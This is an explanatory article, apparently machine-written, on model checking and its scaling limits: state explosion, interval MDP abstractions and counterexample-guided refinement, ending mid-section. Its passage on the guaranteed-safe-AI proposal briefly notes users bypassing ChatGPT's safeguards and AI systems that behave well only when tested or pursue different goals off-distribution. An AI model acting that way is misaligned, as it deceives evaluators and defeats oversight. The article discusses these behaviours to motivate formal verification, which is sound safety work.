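# Model checking in rich environments: state explosion, abstraction refinement, and the prospects for open worlds with learned models

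## What does model checking prove, and what must it be given?

Model checking automatically proves or refutes that every behaviour of a mathematical model satisfies a stated property. Clarke and Lerda (2007), in *Model Checking*, trace it to work by Clarke and Emerson in 1981 and, independently, by Queille and Sifakis in 1982. Intel later had to recall a large number of Pentium processors over a design bug, and researchers then showed that formal verification could have caught it. Chip makers took up model checking after the recall. Engineers have since applied it and related methods to communication protocols, software, pacemakers and robots.

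The user has to supply a model of the system and its surroundings, and a property written in a formal language. The tool then returns either a proof that the model satisfies the property or a run that violates it.

### A robot, a cart and six cells

As an example, a warehouse floor has six cells in two rows, numbered 1 to 3 along the top and 4 to 6 along the bottom. A robot starts in cell 1 and has to carry a box to cell 3. A cart goes back and forth between cells 2 and 5, across the robot's route. At every tick of a clock, the robot drives one cell east if the cell ahead is free, and otherwise waits. Once in cell 3, it stays there. At the same tick, the cart either stays where it is or crosses to the other cell, and nobody knows in advance which. The robot must never enter an occupied cell.

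A state is a complete description of the modelled system and its environment at one moment. Here a state is a pair of numbers, the robot's cell followed by the cart's, so (1, 2) means the robot is in cell 1 and the cart is in cell 2. Each can be in any of six cells, which gives 36 states. The states and the moves allowed between them form a transition system, and the safety property is that no run reaches a state where the two numbers are equal.

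The checker starts from (1, 2) and follows every possible move. The robot has to wait, while the cart may stay or cross, so the next state is either (1, 2) again or (1, 5). In (1, 5) the cell ahead is free, so the robot drives. If the cart stays, the next state is (2, 5), which is harmless. If the cart crosses, the next state is (2, 2), a collision. The search stops there and prints the counterexample trace (1, 2), (1, 5), (2, 2). Clarke, in *Model Checking*, calls this feature "extremely useful for finding obscure errors". An engineer can see from the trace that the controller reacts to where the cart is and ignores where it may be one tick later.

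Suppose the warehouse now fits an interlock that holds the cart in cell 5 whenever it is there and the robot stands in cell 1 or 2. The search runs again, and this time it runs out of new states:

| State (robot, cart) | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2), (1, 5) |
| (1, 5) | (2, 5) |
| (2, 5) | (3, 5) |
| (3, 5) | (3, 5), (3, 2) |
| (3, 2) | (3, 2), (3, 5) |

Only five of the 36 states can occur, and none of them is a collision. Because every listed successor is already in the table, the result holds for runs of any length, including infinite ones.

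Temporal logic expresses properties of this kind, which concern behavior over time. "Always p" means that p holds in every state of a run, and "eventually p" means that it holds in at least one. "p until q" means that q comes true at some point and p holds in every state before that. The safety property above is an "always" property. The interlocked warehouse satisfies it but fails "eventually the robot is in cell 3", because the model allows the cart to stay in cell 2 forever. The counterexample is a loop in which the state (1, 2) repeats without end. A system can therefore be provably safe but useless, and a user who specifies only safety will not learn from the proof that the system is useless.

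### Probabilities and policies

The cart in this model may do anything at any time. An engineer often knows something about how likely its movements are and wants to calculate the probability of an event. The usual model is then a Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a function that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and available action. A policy is a rule that picks each action, in general based on the whole run so far. Once a policy is fixed, chance alone determines how the run continues, so events such as "a collision occurs" have definite probabilities.

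Let the robot now shuttle between cells 1 and 3 all day without an interlock, under the policy of entering cell 2 only when it is free. Suppose that whenever the cart is in cell 5, it turns back into cell 2 with probability 0.00002 per step. A collision can happen only on a step when the robot enters cell 2, and in 100 steps it can do so at most 50 times. The chance of a collision within 100 steps is therefore at most 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001. PRISM, a widely used tool for probabilistic model checking, has a compact notation for such claims:

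`P<=0.001 [ F<=100 "collision" ]`

The F stands for "eventually" and the 100 is the horizon, the number of time steps over which the property must hold. The guarantee covers only those steps. Over 10,000 steps, the same argument gives a bound of only 0.1.

A tool does not depend on spotting a shortcut like this one. It works backwards from the end of the horizon. Write p_k(s) for the highest probability, over all policies, of a collision within k steps of state s. Every collision state has the value 1, and every other state starts with p_0(s) = 0. Then, for the remaining states,

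p_k(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. After 100 rounds the value at the starting state is the answer. Taking the minimum in place of the maximum gives the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, and the actions that attain it make up such a policy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the first task verification, where a bound has to hold whatever the policy does, and the second synthesis. To check one particular policy, the tool replaces the maximum with that policy's own choices. Each round passes over every state, which is affordable for 36 of them, but the number of states multiplies with every object or variable that the modeller adds.

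When a model checker synthesizes a policy, the result depends heavily on the property it is given. PRISM's tutorial *Robot navigation* has a robot on another six-cell grid with a hazard next to its starting corner. Driving east takes the robot into the hazard with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it in place. Driving south takes it to a clear cell with probability 0.4, into the hazard with 0.1, and into a dead end with 0.5. For the query "what is the highest probability of reaching the goal?", the tutorial's transition probabilities give 0.5, and the policy that achieves this keeps driving east until the robot enters the hazard, which happens with probability 1. For the query "what is the highest probability of reaching the goal without entering the hazard first?", the answer drops to 0.4 and the policy goes south. Both answers are correct, because the first query does not rule out entering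 the hazard.

These methods are also used in practice. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes mobile robots in offices and care homes whose control software repeatedly solves MDPs of this sort as the map of the building changes. It also describes a planner for underwater vehicles whose policies outperformed the existing hand-designed ones in a real-world trial.

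### How this differs from testing

If each entry into the warehouse aisle carries a 0.00002 risk of collision, there is about a 98 percent chance that a trial of 1,000 entries would produce no collisions. The checker would still find the collision, because it examines the rare move along with the common ones. The frequencies from the trial may not carry over at all if the cart is controlled by an adversary, or by a person whose habits change once robots arrive.

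One advantage of testing is that it exercises the actual robot on the actual floor, whereas a model checker analyzes only a model of them. PRISM's manual describes the analysis as one "against the constructed model". If a worker leaves a pallet in cell 3, or the interlock sticks, the robot hits the pallet even though the proof about the five states remains valid.

Even careful models contain gaps of this sort. In PRISM's *Robot Coordination* case study, two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid and try to swap places. The model counts a crash only when both robots end a step in the same square. The robots do better on grids with an even number of squares per side, because they tend to jump over each other along the diagonal instead of landing in the same square. Real robots moving this way would collide. The computed probabilities are correct for the model, but an engineer would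 have to add this kind of crash to the model before relying on its results in a factory.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

AI safety researchers became interested in model checking because tests may miss their hardest cases. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months and that users got around its safeguards within a day of release. It also raises the possibility of a system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. It concludes that safety-critical AI needs quantitative guarantees of the kind society expects for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that experiments alone cannot supply them.

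The design they propose has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its environment. A safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a certificate that others can check without repeating the search. In the warehouse example, these parts are the transition system, the "never in the same cell" property and the exhaustive search. The paper's own examples are much more ambitious, ranging from code translation through household robots to stabilising the climate.

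Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. World models range from none at all, through black-box simulators trained on data, to models formally verified against the laws of physics. Verifiers range from no guarantee, through ad-hoc tests and automated attacks, to a sound upper bound on the probability of failure and, at the top, a proof short enough for people to read. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels count as strong guarantees. Model checking is among them if the tool's numerical methods are sound. Because nobody can predict human behaviour accurately, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating it in the same way as the cart above, by allowing a set of behaviours without assigning probabilities and requiring safety under each one.

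The proof holds only relative to the world model, and the paper calculates how much errors in the model could weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 100, this is about 0.990, so the chance of failure could be as high as about 1 percent, ten times the collision bound of 0.001. Past a certain point, improving the model helps more than tightening the proof. It is harder to say whether anyone can know ε for an open environment.

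### The 2023 exchange on feasibility

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, had argued for this design in earlier forum posts. Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* contains a "Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis", which holds that a formally verified checker could become able to establish high-confidence bounds on what a trained policy does, relative to a world model and safety requirements. Powerful AI would help with the search, but this help would affect only how much computation it takes, not whether the result is correct. Early on, a commenter under *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of the plan from the same forum community, listed the hypothesis among their core disagreements.

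*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (Dalrymple, 2023) states the doubt most clearly. One of its thirteen problems is that an AI system may pursue the right goal wherever anyone has tested it and the wrong one elsewhere. Dalrymple argued that only a statement about all states can rule this out. Since nobody will know enough about the world to exclude every unlucky coincidence, he proposed to settle for guaranteed bounds on probability, using probabilistic model checking.

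A commenter replied that they did not believe the model checking was feasible, "even in principle". Existing tools for neural networks, such as COOL-MC, first query the network to assemble a Markov chain (an MDP with the choices already made) and then verify the chain. The commenter argued that any adequate world model would have too many states and actions for this. The developer could run the process until the budget ran out and accept that some state-action pairs were missing, or lump states together and get a result that depended on the quality of the lumping. The commenter asked whether this trade-off could be avoided.

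Dalrymple agreed that verifying real-world systems involves reducing uncountably many states to finitely many, probably with learned groupings, and that computing time trades off against the tightness of the bound. But he maintained that sound probabilistic bounds can be obtained in finite time even for an uncountable model. He said these bounds might be too loose to justify trusting a policy, but the policy would then stay confined, so the approach would fail without releasing a runaway AI.

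He has the stronger argument here. Of the commenter's two options, leaving out state-action pairs can hide a collision, while lumping states together need not. An abstraction is a smaller model in which each abstract state stands for many concrete ones, and it is sound if it includes every behaviour of the model it stands for. Suppose someone merges cells 2 and 3 of the interlocked warehouse into a single zone. A robot parked safely in cell 3 now looks the same as a robot in cell 2, so the abstraction allows a collision whenever the cart is in cell 2. The merge therefore prevents a proof of safety even though the warehouse is safe, but it does not produce a false proof.

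Getting a sound bound in finite time is easy, however. "The probability of catastrophe is at most 1" is sound for any system and takes no computing. The difficulty lies in getting a bound low enough to act on, and Dalrymple was hardly more optimistic about that than his critic. "I don't expect existing model-checking methods to scale well", he wrote. He expected to need AI heuristics in the search for certificates, and kinds of argument beyond a single large lumping of states. Those would depend on a framework for building world models out of parts, which he considered the hard part. The commenter answered that this made a lot of sense.

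The research programme that Dalrymple went on to direct at ARIA, a British government research funder, still works from much the same diagnosis. Its revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), keeps the models, specifications and certificates. It describes the state spaces of physical systems with neural controllers as too large for techniques developed for discrete, hand-written programs. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where the environment is much narrower than the world at large.

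The exchange therefore left open a question of degree. There is always some sound bound on the chance that an AI system will do harm when it acts in a rich environment with a world model partly learned from data. It is much less clear whether, within a few years and with a practical amount of effort, anyone will be able to compute a bound tight enough to justify letting the system act, or how long a horizon that bound would cover.

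## Why does exhaustive checking fail in large or continuous environments?

A state describes everything in the model at once, so the number of states is a product, like the warehouse's 6 × 6 = 36. A robot with 100 possible positions and 10 battery levels has 1,000 states. Adding a second identical robot brings the total to a million, because any state of the first can occur with any state of the second. Three robots have a billion states, and ten have 10^30. Computer scientists call this exponential growth in states, as a model gains components, variables or dimensions, state explosion.

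Some combinations may never occur, as in the warehouse with the interlock, but robots that move independently can get into nearly every combination. If the ten robots are interchangeable, a checker can treat states that differ only by swapping robots as the same state. This divides the count by about 3.6 million but still leaves roughly 3 × 10^23 states.

The number of states grows quickly even in a simple game. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses a children's board game to introduce Storm, another widely used probabilistic model checker. The players try to pick all the fruit from some trees before a raven reaches the orchard, and a die determines whether they pick fruit or the raven moves. A version with two trees, two pieces of fruit on each and a raven two steps away has 90 states. Eighty of them occur while the game is running, because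 the trees can be in eight configurations, the raven in two positions and the die in five conditions (not yet thrown, or showing one of four symbols). The other ten are final states. The full game, with four trees and four pieces of fruit on each, has about 22,500 states. It would have more if the model included details that have no effect on who wins, such as the number of players and the contents of the basket. Adding a counter with no upper limit would make the number of states infinite, and the exploration would run until it hit a preset cap.

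Ordinary program variables can add even more states than fruit trees. *The fast and the capacious* (2024), which presents the GPUexplore 3.0 model checker for graphics processors, gives the example of a program that copies one 32-bit integer into another. The previous version of the tool stored each process as an explicit graph, so it would have needed at least 2^32 states, about 4.3 billion, to distinguish the possible values of the copy.

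### What current tools can hold

PRISM's default engine can normally handle 10^7 to 10^8 states on a typical PC, according to PRISM's website. That is easily enough for two of the robots above, but not for three. PRISM also has an explicit engine, which lists every reachable state. *Explicit engine* (Klein, 2018), a post on PRISM's developer forum, puts that engine's practical limit at about 10^6 to 10^7 states, depending on memory. A third, symbolic engine stores whole sets of states as diagrams. It has analysed some case studies with 10^10 or 10^11 states, but this works only for models with enough structure, according to PRISM's manual page *Computation engines*. Four robots have 10^12 states, more than any of those case studies.

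*UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026), a paper by developers of PRISM, Storm and several other tools, reports that probabilistic checkers very often keep an explicit list of every state, transition and probability in memory. If each transition takes 16 bytes, half for its probability and half for the number of the next state, a model with 10^8 states and ten transitions from each needs 16 GB.

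More hardware helps only a little, because each additional robot multiplies the states by 1,000. Even a disk with a hundred times the capacity of main memory does not make room for one more robot. Hartmanns and Hermanns (2015), in *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*, did significantly extend the range of models they could check by splitting the state space into parts and keeping most of them on disk.

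Checking models without probabilities has become much faster. GPUexplore 3.0 explores up to 144 million states per second on a single graphics card, while the older tool LTSmin explores 20 million on 32 processor cores. Using four cards was at most 1.9 times as fast as using one. At 144 million states per second, visiting 10^30 states would take about 2 × 10^14 years. Memory would run out long before then, because even at one bit per state, 10^30 states would fill about 4 × 10^18 cards with 32 GB each. The tool Grapple saves memory by keeping only a compressed fingerprint of each visited state, but two states can share a fingerprint, so it can miss states without detecting it. Grapple can therefore find errors in very large models but cannot prove that there are none.

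### Why no shortcut works for every model

Checking takes little work relative to the number of states. To prove an "always" property, a search visits each reachable state and follows each move once, so a model twice the size takes about twice the work. For MDPs, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* that the probability of reaching a set of states can be found with a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Most tools that enter competitions nevertheless use variants of value iteration, which repeats the round-by-round calculation from the previous section until the values settle. These variants need exponential time in the worst case.

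The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the size of the model. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a model of an attack on Bitcoin with only 11,475 states. Storm reduced this to 7,551 by merging equivalent states, and another tool then solved a query on the smaller model in 13 seconds. Storm's own algorithm had not solved the same query after two minutes, when the researchers stopped it.

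Engineers describe a model with 10^30 states in a short program, which might define one robot and declare ten copies of it. Deciding whether a bad state is reachable is PSPACE-hard relative to the length of that program, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This is because a compact model can simulate a computer. Let n on/off variables stand for n bits of memory, and let each move of the model carry out one step of a computation. The bad state is then reachable exactly when the computation ends with a particular answer. A method that quickly checked every compact model would therefore quickly solve every problem in PSPACE, including the well-known hard problems of scheduling and logic. Few researchers believe such a method exists, although nobody has ruled it out. For compactly described MDPs the problem is EXPTIME-hard,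 so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can handle every instance.

These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast for all models, but not methods that exploit the structure of a particular model. For example, if ten identical robots never interact, an engineer only needs to check one of them.

### Continuous spaces

Position, speed and temperature vary continuously, so a model that includes them has infinitely many states. The standard model for such a system is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes, such as "driving" and "braking". Each mode has its own equations for how the continuous variables change, and the automaton jumps to another mode when the variables meet some condition.

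Reachability is undecidable for general hybrid automata, meaning no algorithm can correctly determine for every such model whether it can reach a bad state. A single real number can hold an unlimited amount of information. A variable with the value 1/2^n, for example, can serve as a counter that stores the whole number n, since halving the variable adds one to n and doubling it subtracts one. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. An algorithm that decided reachability for every hybrid automaton could therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

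A verifier can still give a reliable answer in many cases if it is allowed to return "don't know" in others. The usual approach is to divide the space into cells and treat each cell as one abstract state. With n dimensions and k cells along each, there are k^n cells. A drone's position and velocity have six dimensions, so 20 cells along each give 64 million cells. Adding its orientation and angular velocity gives 12 dimensions and about 4 × 10^15 cells. A limit of ten million cells would allow fewer than four per dimension in the 12-dimensional model, so a 30-metre aisle would be divided into three cells, each 10 metres long.

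### From a noisy continuous system to an interval MDP

Real machines are also subject to random disturbances, so the cells need transition probabilities. The difficulty is that these depend on where in the cell the machine is. A robot near the edge of a cell is more likely to leave it than a robot in the middle. The solution is an interval MDP, in which each transition probability has only a lower and an upper bound. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, set out the construction for a system whose next state depends on its current state, the chosen action and random noise:

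1. Divide the state space into cells, and merge everything that may be unsafe into a single cell that the model never leaves once it has entered.
2. Divide the possible values of the noise into pieces, and calculate the probability of each piece.
3. For each combination of cell, action and noise piece, calculate a reach set, a region that contains every point where the system could be one step later. An overestimate is good enough.
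4. For each target cell, add up the probabilities of the noise pieces whose reach set lies entirely inside the target. This is the lower bound. Then add up the probabilities of all the pieces whose reach set at least touches the target. This is the upper bound.

The tool then solves the interval MDP for the worst case. The unsafe cell takes the place of the collision states, and the recursion from the previous section for p_k(s), the highest collision probability within k steps, gains a second maximum:

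p_k(s) = max over actions a, and over distributions q in Q(s, a), of Σ q(s′) · p_{k−1}(s′),

where Q(s, a) contains every probability distribution that respects the bounds. When the goal is to find a safe policy, the tool picks the action with the lowest risk but still assumes the worst distribution for it. The true probabilities lie within the bounds wherever in the cell the system happens to be. The real risk therefore cannot exceed the calculated one, and the abstraction is sound.

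The set Q(s, a) can have a huge number of corners. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives a family of intervals for which the set has nearly 3.9 million corners with 21 possible next states. A tool can avoid listing them by giving every next state its lower bound and then assigning the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper bounds.

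The number of transitions is often a bigger problem than the number of cells. Bahmani and colleagues tested their algorithms on interval MDPs for guiding a drone to a target in gusty conditions. The finest model had about three times as many states as the coarsest (2,430 versus 787), but almost 29 times as many transitions (14.9 million versus about 520,000). One reason is that a disturbed movement can end in many more cells when the cells are small. Software support for interval MDPs is also narrower than for ordinary MDPs. In PRISM, only the explicit engine accepts uncertain transition probabilities, so continuous systems modelled this way are subject to the lowest of the tool's size limits.

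### Why coarse cells give loose bounds

Suppose a robot moves along a 3-metre aisle towards a wall. At each step, it moves forward 0.1 metres with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 its wheels slip and it stays where it is. It can cover at most 1 metre in 10 steps, so its probability of hitting the wall in that time is 0.

If we divide the aisle into three cells of 1 metre each, the abstraction records only that a robot in the first cell is somewhere between 0 and 1. After a forward move, its position is between 0.1 and 1.1, so it could be in either the first or the second cell. The probability of advancing to the second cell is therefore between 0 and 0.8, and the probability of staying in the first is between 0.2 and 1. In the worst case, the robot is always at the front edge of its cell and each forward move carries it into the next one, so the abstract robot can reach the wall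 in three steps, whereas the real one needs 30.

| Cell length | Number of cells | Upper bound on the probability of a collision within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3 | 0.99992 |
| 0.5 m | 6 | 0.967 |
| 0.25 m | 12 | 0 |

All three bounds are sound because none is below the true value of 0, but only the last is useful. The bounds also depend on the horizon. Over 20 steps the real robot still cannot get past the 2-metre mark, but the bound from the 12-cell model rises to 0.99, and it takes 21 cells to bring it back to 0. The error from discarding the exact position builds up at every step, so a guarantee over more steps needs finer cells, even for the same robot.

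Coarse cells also make it harder to prove that something good will eventually happen. Suppose the aisle ends at a charging dock instead of a wall. The real robot eventually reaches the dock with probability 1. But if the cells are longer than 0.1 metres, the lower bound on the probability of advancing is 0, so the abstraction allows a robot that never leaves its first cell. Bahmani and colleagues call interval MDPs with such transitions unstable, and show that checking complex temporal properties on them amounts to solving a game against an opponent who can block those transitions. When every possible transition has a positive lower bound, much of the analysis can use the far simpler methods for ordinary MDPs.

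Bounding the probability of each target cell separately loses further information. In an example from Gracia and Lahijanian, the noise falls into five pieces with a probability of 1/5 each. One of these pieces always takes the system from its starting cell into one of two cells, so together the two must have a probability of at least 1/5. But the reach set fits inside neither cell, so each has a lower bound of 0, and the interval MDP allows a distribution in which both have probability 0. Gracia and Lahijanian fix this with a model that assigns the 1/5 to the pair and leaves open only which of the two cells the system enters. They prove that the resulting bounds are never looser than those of the interval MDP on the same cells. Their model needs no additional cells, but it does not change how the number of cells grows with dimension.

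### How few cells could ever be enough?

All the figures so far come from uniform grids, and a better division of the space might need far fewer cells. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025) proved a limit that applies to every possible division in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*. They write that decades of work on abstractions had produced no formal result on the tradeoff between size and accuracy.

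One approach treats an abstraction as lossy compression. A JPEG file takes up fewer bits than the original photograph, but the picture reconstructed from it is slightly wrong. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the smallest error that any compression scheme can achieve with a given number of bits. In an abstraction, the photograph corresponds to a trajectory, the sequence of l states that the system passes through from a starting point. The compressed file is the name of the cell that contains the starting point, and the reconstruction is the set of all trajectories that the abstraction allows from that cell. An abstraction with N cells can therefore produce only N different reconstructions, however many trajectories the real system has.

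Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer define the error for one starting point as the squared distance between the real trajectory and the farthest trajectory the abstraction allows, divided by the number of steps l. They use the farthest one because a safety proof has to cover every trajectory the abstraction allows. The overall error D is the average of these errors over all starting points, weighted by a probability distribution.

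The proof uses the smallest ball that contains each reconstructed set. The error for a trajectory is at least the squared distance from the trajectory to the ball's center plus the squared radius of the ball, with the sum again divided by l. The first term is the error of an ordinary compression scheme that represents each trajectory by one of N points, and a known theorem bounds it from below. The second term cannot be small for every set, because the N sets must together cover all the system's trajectories.

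In a slightly simplified form, the result for a system with n dimensions is

N ≥ (A / D)^(n/2), where

A = 1 / (l · c^(2/n)) · [ (n/2) · e^(2h/n − 1) / Γ(1 + n/2)^(2/n) + e^(2h_∞/n) ].

Here h is the entropy of the trajectories, which measures how widely they spread out. If they are spread evenly, h is the logarithm of the length, area or volume they occupy. The quantity h_∞ depends only on where the trajectories are most concentrated, and equals h when the spread is even. The constant c describes how tightly the trajectories can cluster within a small ball, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Systems with more complicated behaviour have higher entropy and so need more cells.

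Because D is a squared distance, halving the distance means dividing D by four, which multiplies the required number of cells by 4^(n/2) = 2^n, as in a uniform grid. A better division of the space can reduce the number of cells by some factor, but it cannot slow the rate at which that number grows as accuracy increases. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer also derive a weaker bound that uses the entropy of the starting points instead of the entropy of the trajectories. It applies whenever the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous (nearby points move apart by at most a fixed factor per step) or consist of finitely many linear pieces. Under this bound, the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension for any fixed horizon and sufficiently small error.

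The simplest possible case is an object that stays where it is. Suppose that its position is equally likely to be anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1, and that the squared error may be at most 0.01 per dimension. The formula then gives these minimum numbers of cells, for any horizon:

| Dimensions | Minimum for any division | Uniform grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 81 | 512 |
| 6 | 3,721 | 262,144 |
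| 12 | about 6.9 million | about 69 billion |

In 12 dimensions, an ideal division might have up to 10,000 times fewer cells than the grid, if one that good could be found. But between six and 12 dimensions, the minimum number of cells still grows by a factor of about 3.5 with each added dimension. These counts cover only the position of a motionless object.

### The doubling map

Movement can make the problem worse even in one dimension. The doubling map takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. The distance between two nearby points doubles at each step until one of them wraps around. The map is a standard example of chaos, and it is simple enough for Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer to work out the best possible abstraction exactly.

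Plot each trajectory of length l as a point in l-dimensional space, with its successive values as the coordinates. The trajectories then form 2^(l−1) straight segments of equal length. Their total length is the square root of 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(l−1), which equals √((4^l − 1)/3). The best way to cover them with N sets is to cut them into N equal pieces, each with length

L = √((4^l − 1)/3) / N.

This works when N is a multiple of 2^(l−1), so that every segment gets the same number of cuts. For a trajectory somewhere on a piece, the farthest point of the piece is one of its two ends. The distance to that end is equally likely to take any value from L/2 to L, so its average square is 7L²/12. Dividing by l gives the smallest possible average error:

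D = 7(4^l − 1) / (36 · l · N²).

An ordinary grid with N equal cells achieves exactly this error. The grid also allows trajectories off the piece, but none of them is farther away than the ends of the piece. A more sophisticated choice of cells therefore would not reduce the error here.

With an even split, keeping D at or below 0.01 takes 64 cells for 5 steps, 1,536 for 10 steps and 1,048,576 for 20 steps. Over long horizons, each step roughly doubles the number of cells because it doubles any uncertainty about the starting point. To follow this one number for 20 steps, a checker would need about as many states as two of the warehouse robots have together.

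In this example, the general lower bound on the error is about half the true optimum when c has a value suited to small cells. The value of c that holds for cells of any size gives a weaker bound.

Some systems need far fewer cells, even over long horizons. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer also consider systems that settle towards a single resting point at an exponential rate, as a well-designed autopilot might. They divide the space around the resting point into nested shells. Every trajectory moves inwards by at least one shell per step until it reaches the innermost cell, where it stays. If the squared radius halves from each shell to the next, starting from a radius of 1, ten cells keep the error below 0.01 over a sufficiently long horizon, whatever the dimension. This is consistent with the exponential bound because the error is averaged over time, so the inaccurate first steps hardly count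 in a long run and 0.01 becomes an easy target. Checking for a collision in the first second would still require fine cells for the states reached in that second.

### What the theorem leaves open

In practice, grids are usually not optimal. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer tested uniform grids on a three-dimensional nonlinear system over 5 steps, using 10 to 100 cells per side, or 1,000 to a million in total. The average error was generally about 100 times the lower bound. In three dimensions, the required number of cells grows with the power 3/2 of the accuracy, so if the bound were achievable, an ideal abstraction would need only about a thousandth as many cells for the same error. Nobody has built one for this system, and it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the grid. Part of the gap may exist because the bound is too low, and part comes from interval arithmetic, which overestimates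 the set of states reachable from each cell.

The theorem covers only deterministic systems that run by themselves, not systems with random noise or agents that choose their actions, so it does not directly limit the interval MDPs above. Extending it to systems with control inputs is future work, and Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer warn that simply treating the inputs as extra state variables might give bounds that are too pessimistic. It would be surprising if noise and choice made accurate abstraction easy in general, but the theorem does not rule this out.

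The most important limitation of D is that it measures how accurately, on average, an abstraction reproduces everything the system does, while a proof of one property may need very little of that detail. Following the doubling map for 20 steps with an error of 0.01 takes about a million cells, but a single cell is enough to prove that the number always stays between 0 and 1, for any horizon. Likewise, we can prove that the creeping robot never reverses without dividing the aisle. Abstraction refinement exploits this difference by starting with a coarse model and splitting cells only where the proof fails.

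## How does abstraction refinement work, and where does it stall?

For a long time, engineers built abstractions by hand, deciding for each design which details a proof could do without. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) automated this work. Its method, CEGAR, uses false alarms from the abstraction to decide which details to add. Robert Kurshan had published a similar loop in 1994, but his version either kept a variable completely or dropped it. CEGAR can also keep part of the information about a variable, such as whether it is smaller than another one.

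A simple counter shows how the method works and how it can fail. The counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, modulo 1,000, so 998 is followed by 0. The value 501 is unsafe. The counter only takes even values, so it never reaches 501, but a tool has to discover this.

### The loop, step by step

1. Sort the concrete states into groups, which are the abstract states. Allow a move from one group to another whenever at least one state in the first has a move to at least one state in the second. This construction is an existential abstraction.
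2. Check the abstraction. If no run reaches a group with an unsafe state in it, the system is safe and the loop ends. Otherwise, the checker returns an abstract counterexample, which is a sequence of groups that ends in an unsafe one.
3. Replay the counterexample on the concrete model. Take the starting states in the first group, compute all their successors, keep those that lie in the second group, and continue in this way. If any states are left at the end, the violation is real. If the set becomes empty on the way, the counterexample is spurious.
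4. Split the last group that the replay reached. No new group may contain both a state from the replay and a state with a move into the next group. Then go back to step 2.

For the counter, the first abstraction has one group for 501 and another for the remaining 999 values. Since 499 + 2 = 501, the large group has a move to the unsafe one, which the checker reports as a counterexample. The replay starts at 0, whose only successor is 2, not 501, so the counterexample is spurious. The split has to separate 0, which the replay reached, from 499, which has the move to 501. The other 997 values can go on either side.

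One obvious strategy is to split off 499 by itself. The next counterexample then passes through 499, and the tool has to split off the value before it:

| Round | Abstract counterexample | Value split off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | large group → 501 | 499 |
| 2 | large group → 499 → 501 | 497 |
| 3 | large group → 497 → 499 → 501 | 495 |
| … | … | … |
| 250 | large group → 3 → 5 → … → 501 | 1 |
| 251 | large group → 1 → 3 → … → 501 | 999 |
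| … | … | … |
| 499 | large group → 505 → 507 → … → 501 | 503 |

After 499 rounds, the large group contains only even numbers and no move leads out of it, so the next check proves safety. By then the abstraction has 501 groups, while a plain search from 0 would have visited only 500 states.

Clarke and colleagues' own rule puts all the undecided values on the same side as 499. On this counter, it would split off 0, then 2, then 4, and finish after 500 rounds. If the counter runs over all the integers instead of wrapping around, neither strategy finishes. The first strategy continues from 1 to −1, −3 and so on, and theirs continues past 998 to 1,000, 1,002 and so on.

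The predicate "x is even" is enough to prove that the counter never reaches 501. A predicate is a statement that is either true or false of each state, so this one gives two abstract states, even and odd. The counter starts in the even state, every move from there leads back to it, and 501 is odd. The same two-state proof works for the unbounded counter.

### Which results carry over

An existential abstraction is sound because replacing each state of a concrete run with its group gives a run of the abstraction. If safety, or any other property that has to hold on all runs, is proved on the abstraction, it therefore also holds for the concrete system.

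When a property requires some run to exist, proving it on the abstraction does not prove it for the concrete model. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) gives the example of a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. A coarse abstraction of this system satisfies "three steps can lead to 0", but a finer one does not. The property "the robot can always get back to its charger" has the same problem, because the abstraction may contain a route that does not exist in the concrete model.

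Properties with "eventually" do carry over, but their counterexamples are loops. Clarke and colleagues use a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If an abstraction merges green and yellow into "go", the abstract light can stay at "go" forever, so the abstraction violates "the light always turns red again". The tool replays such a loop by unrolling it on the concrete model. One abstract loop can correspond to several concrete loops of different lengths, and the unrolling can take exponentially many rounds to repeat itself. Clarke and colleagues proved that the tool can stop much earlier, after at most as many rounds as there are concrete states in the smallest group on the loop.

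### Why it is hard to choose a good split

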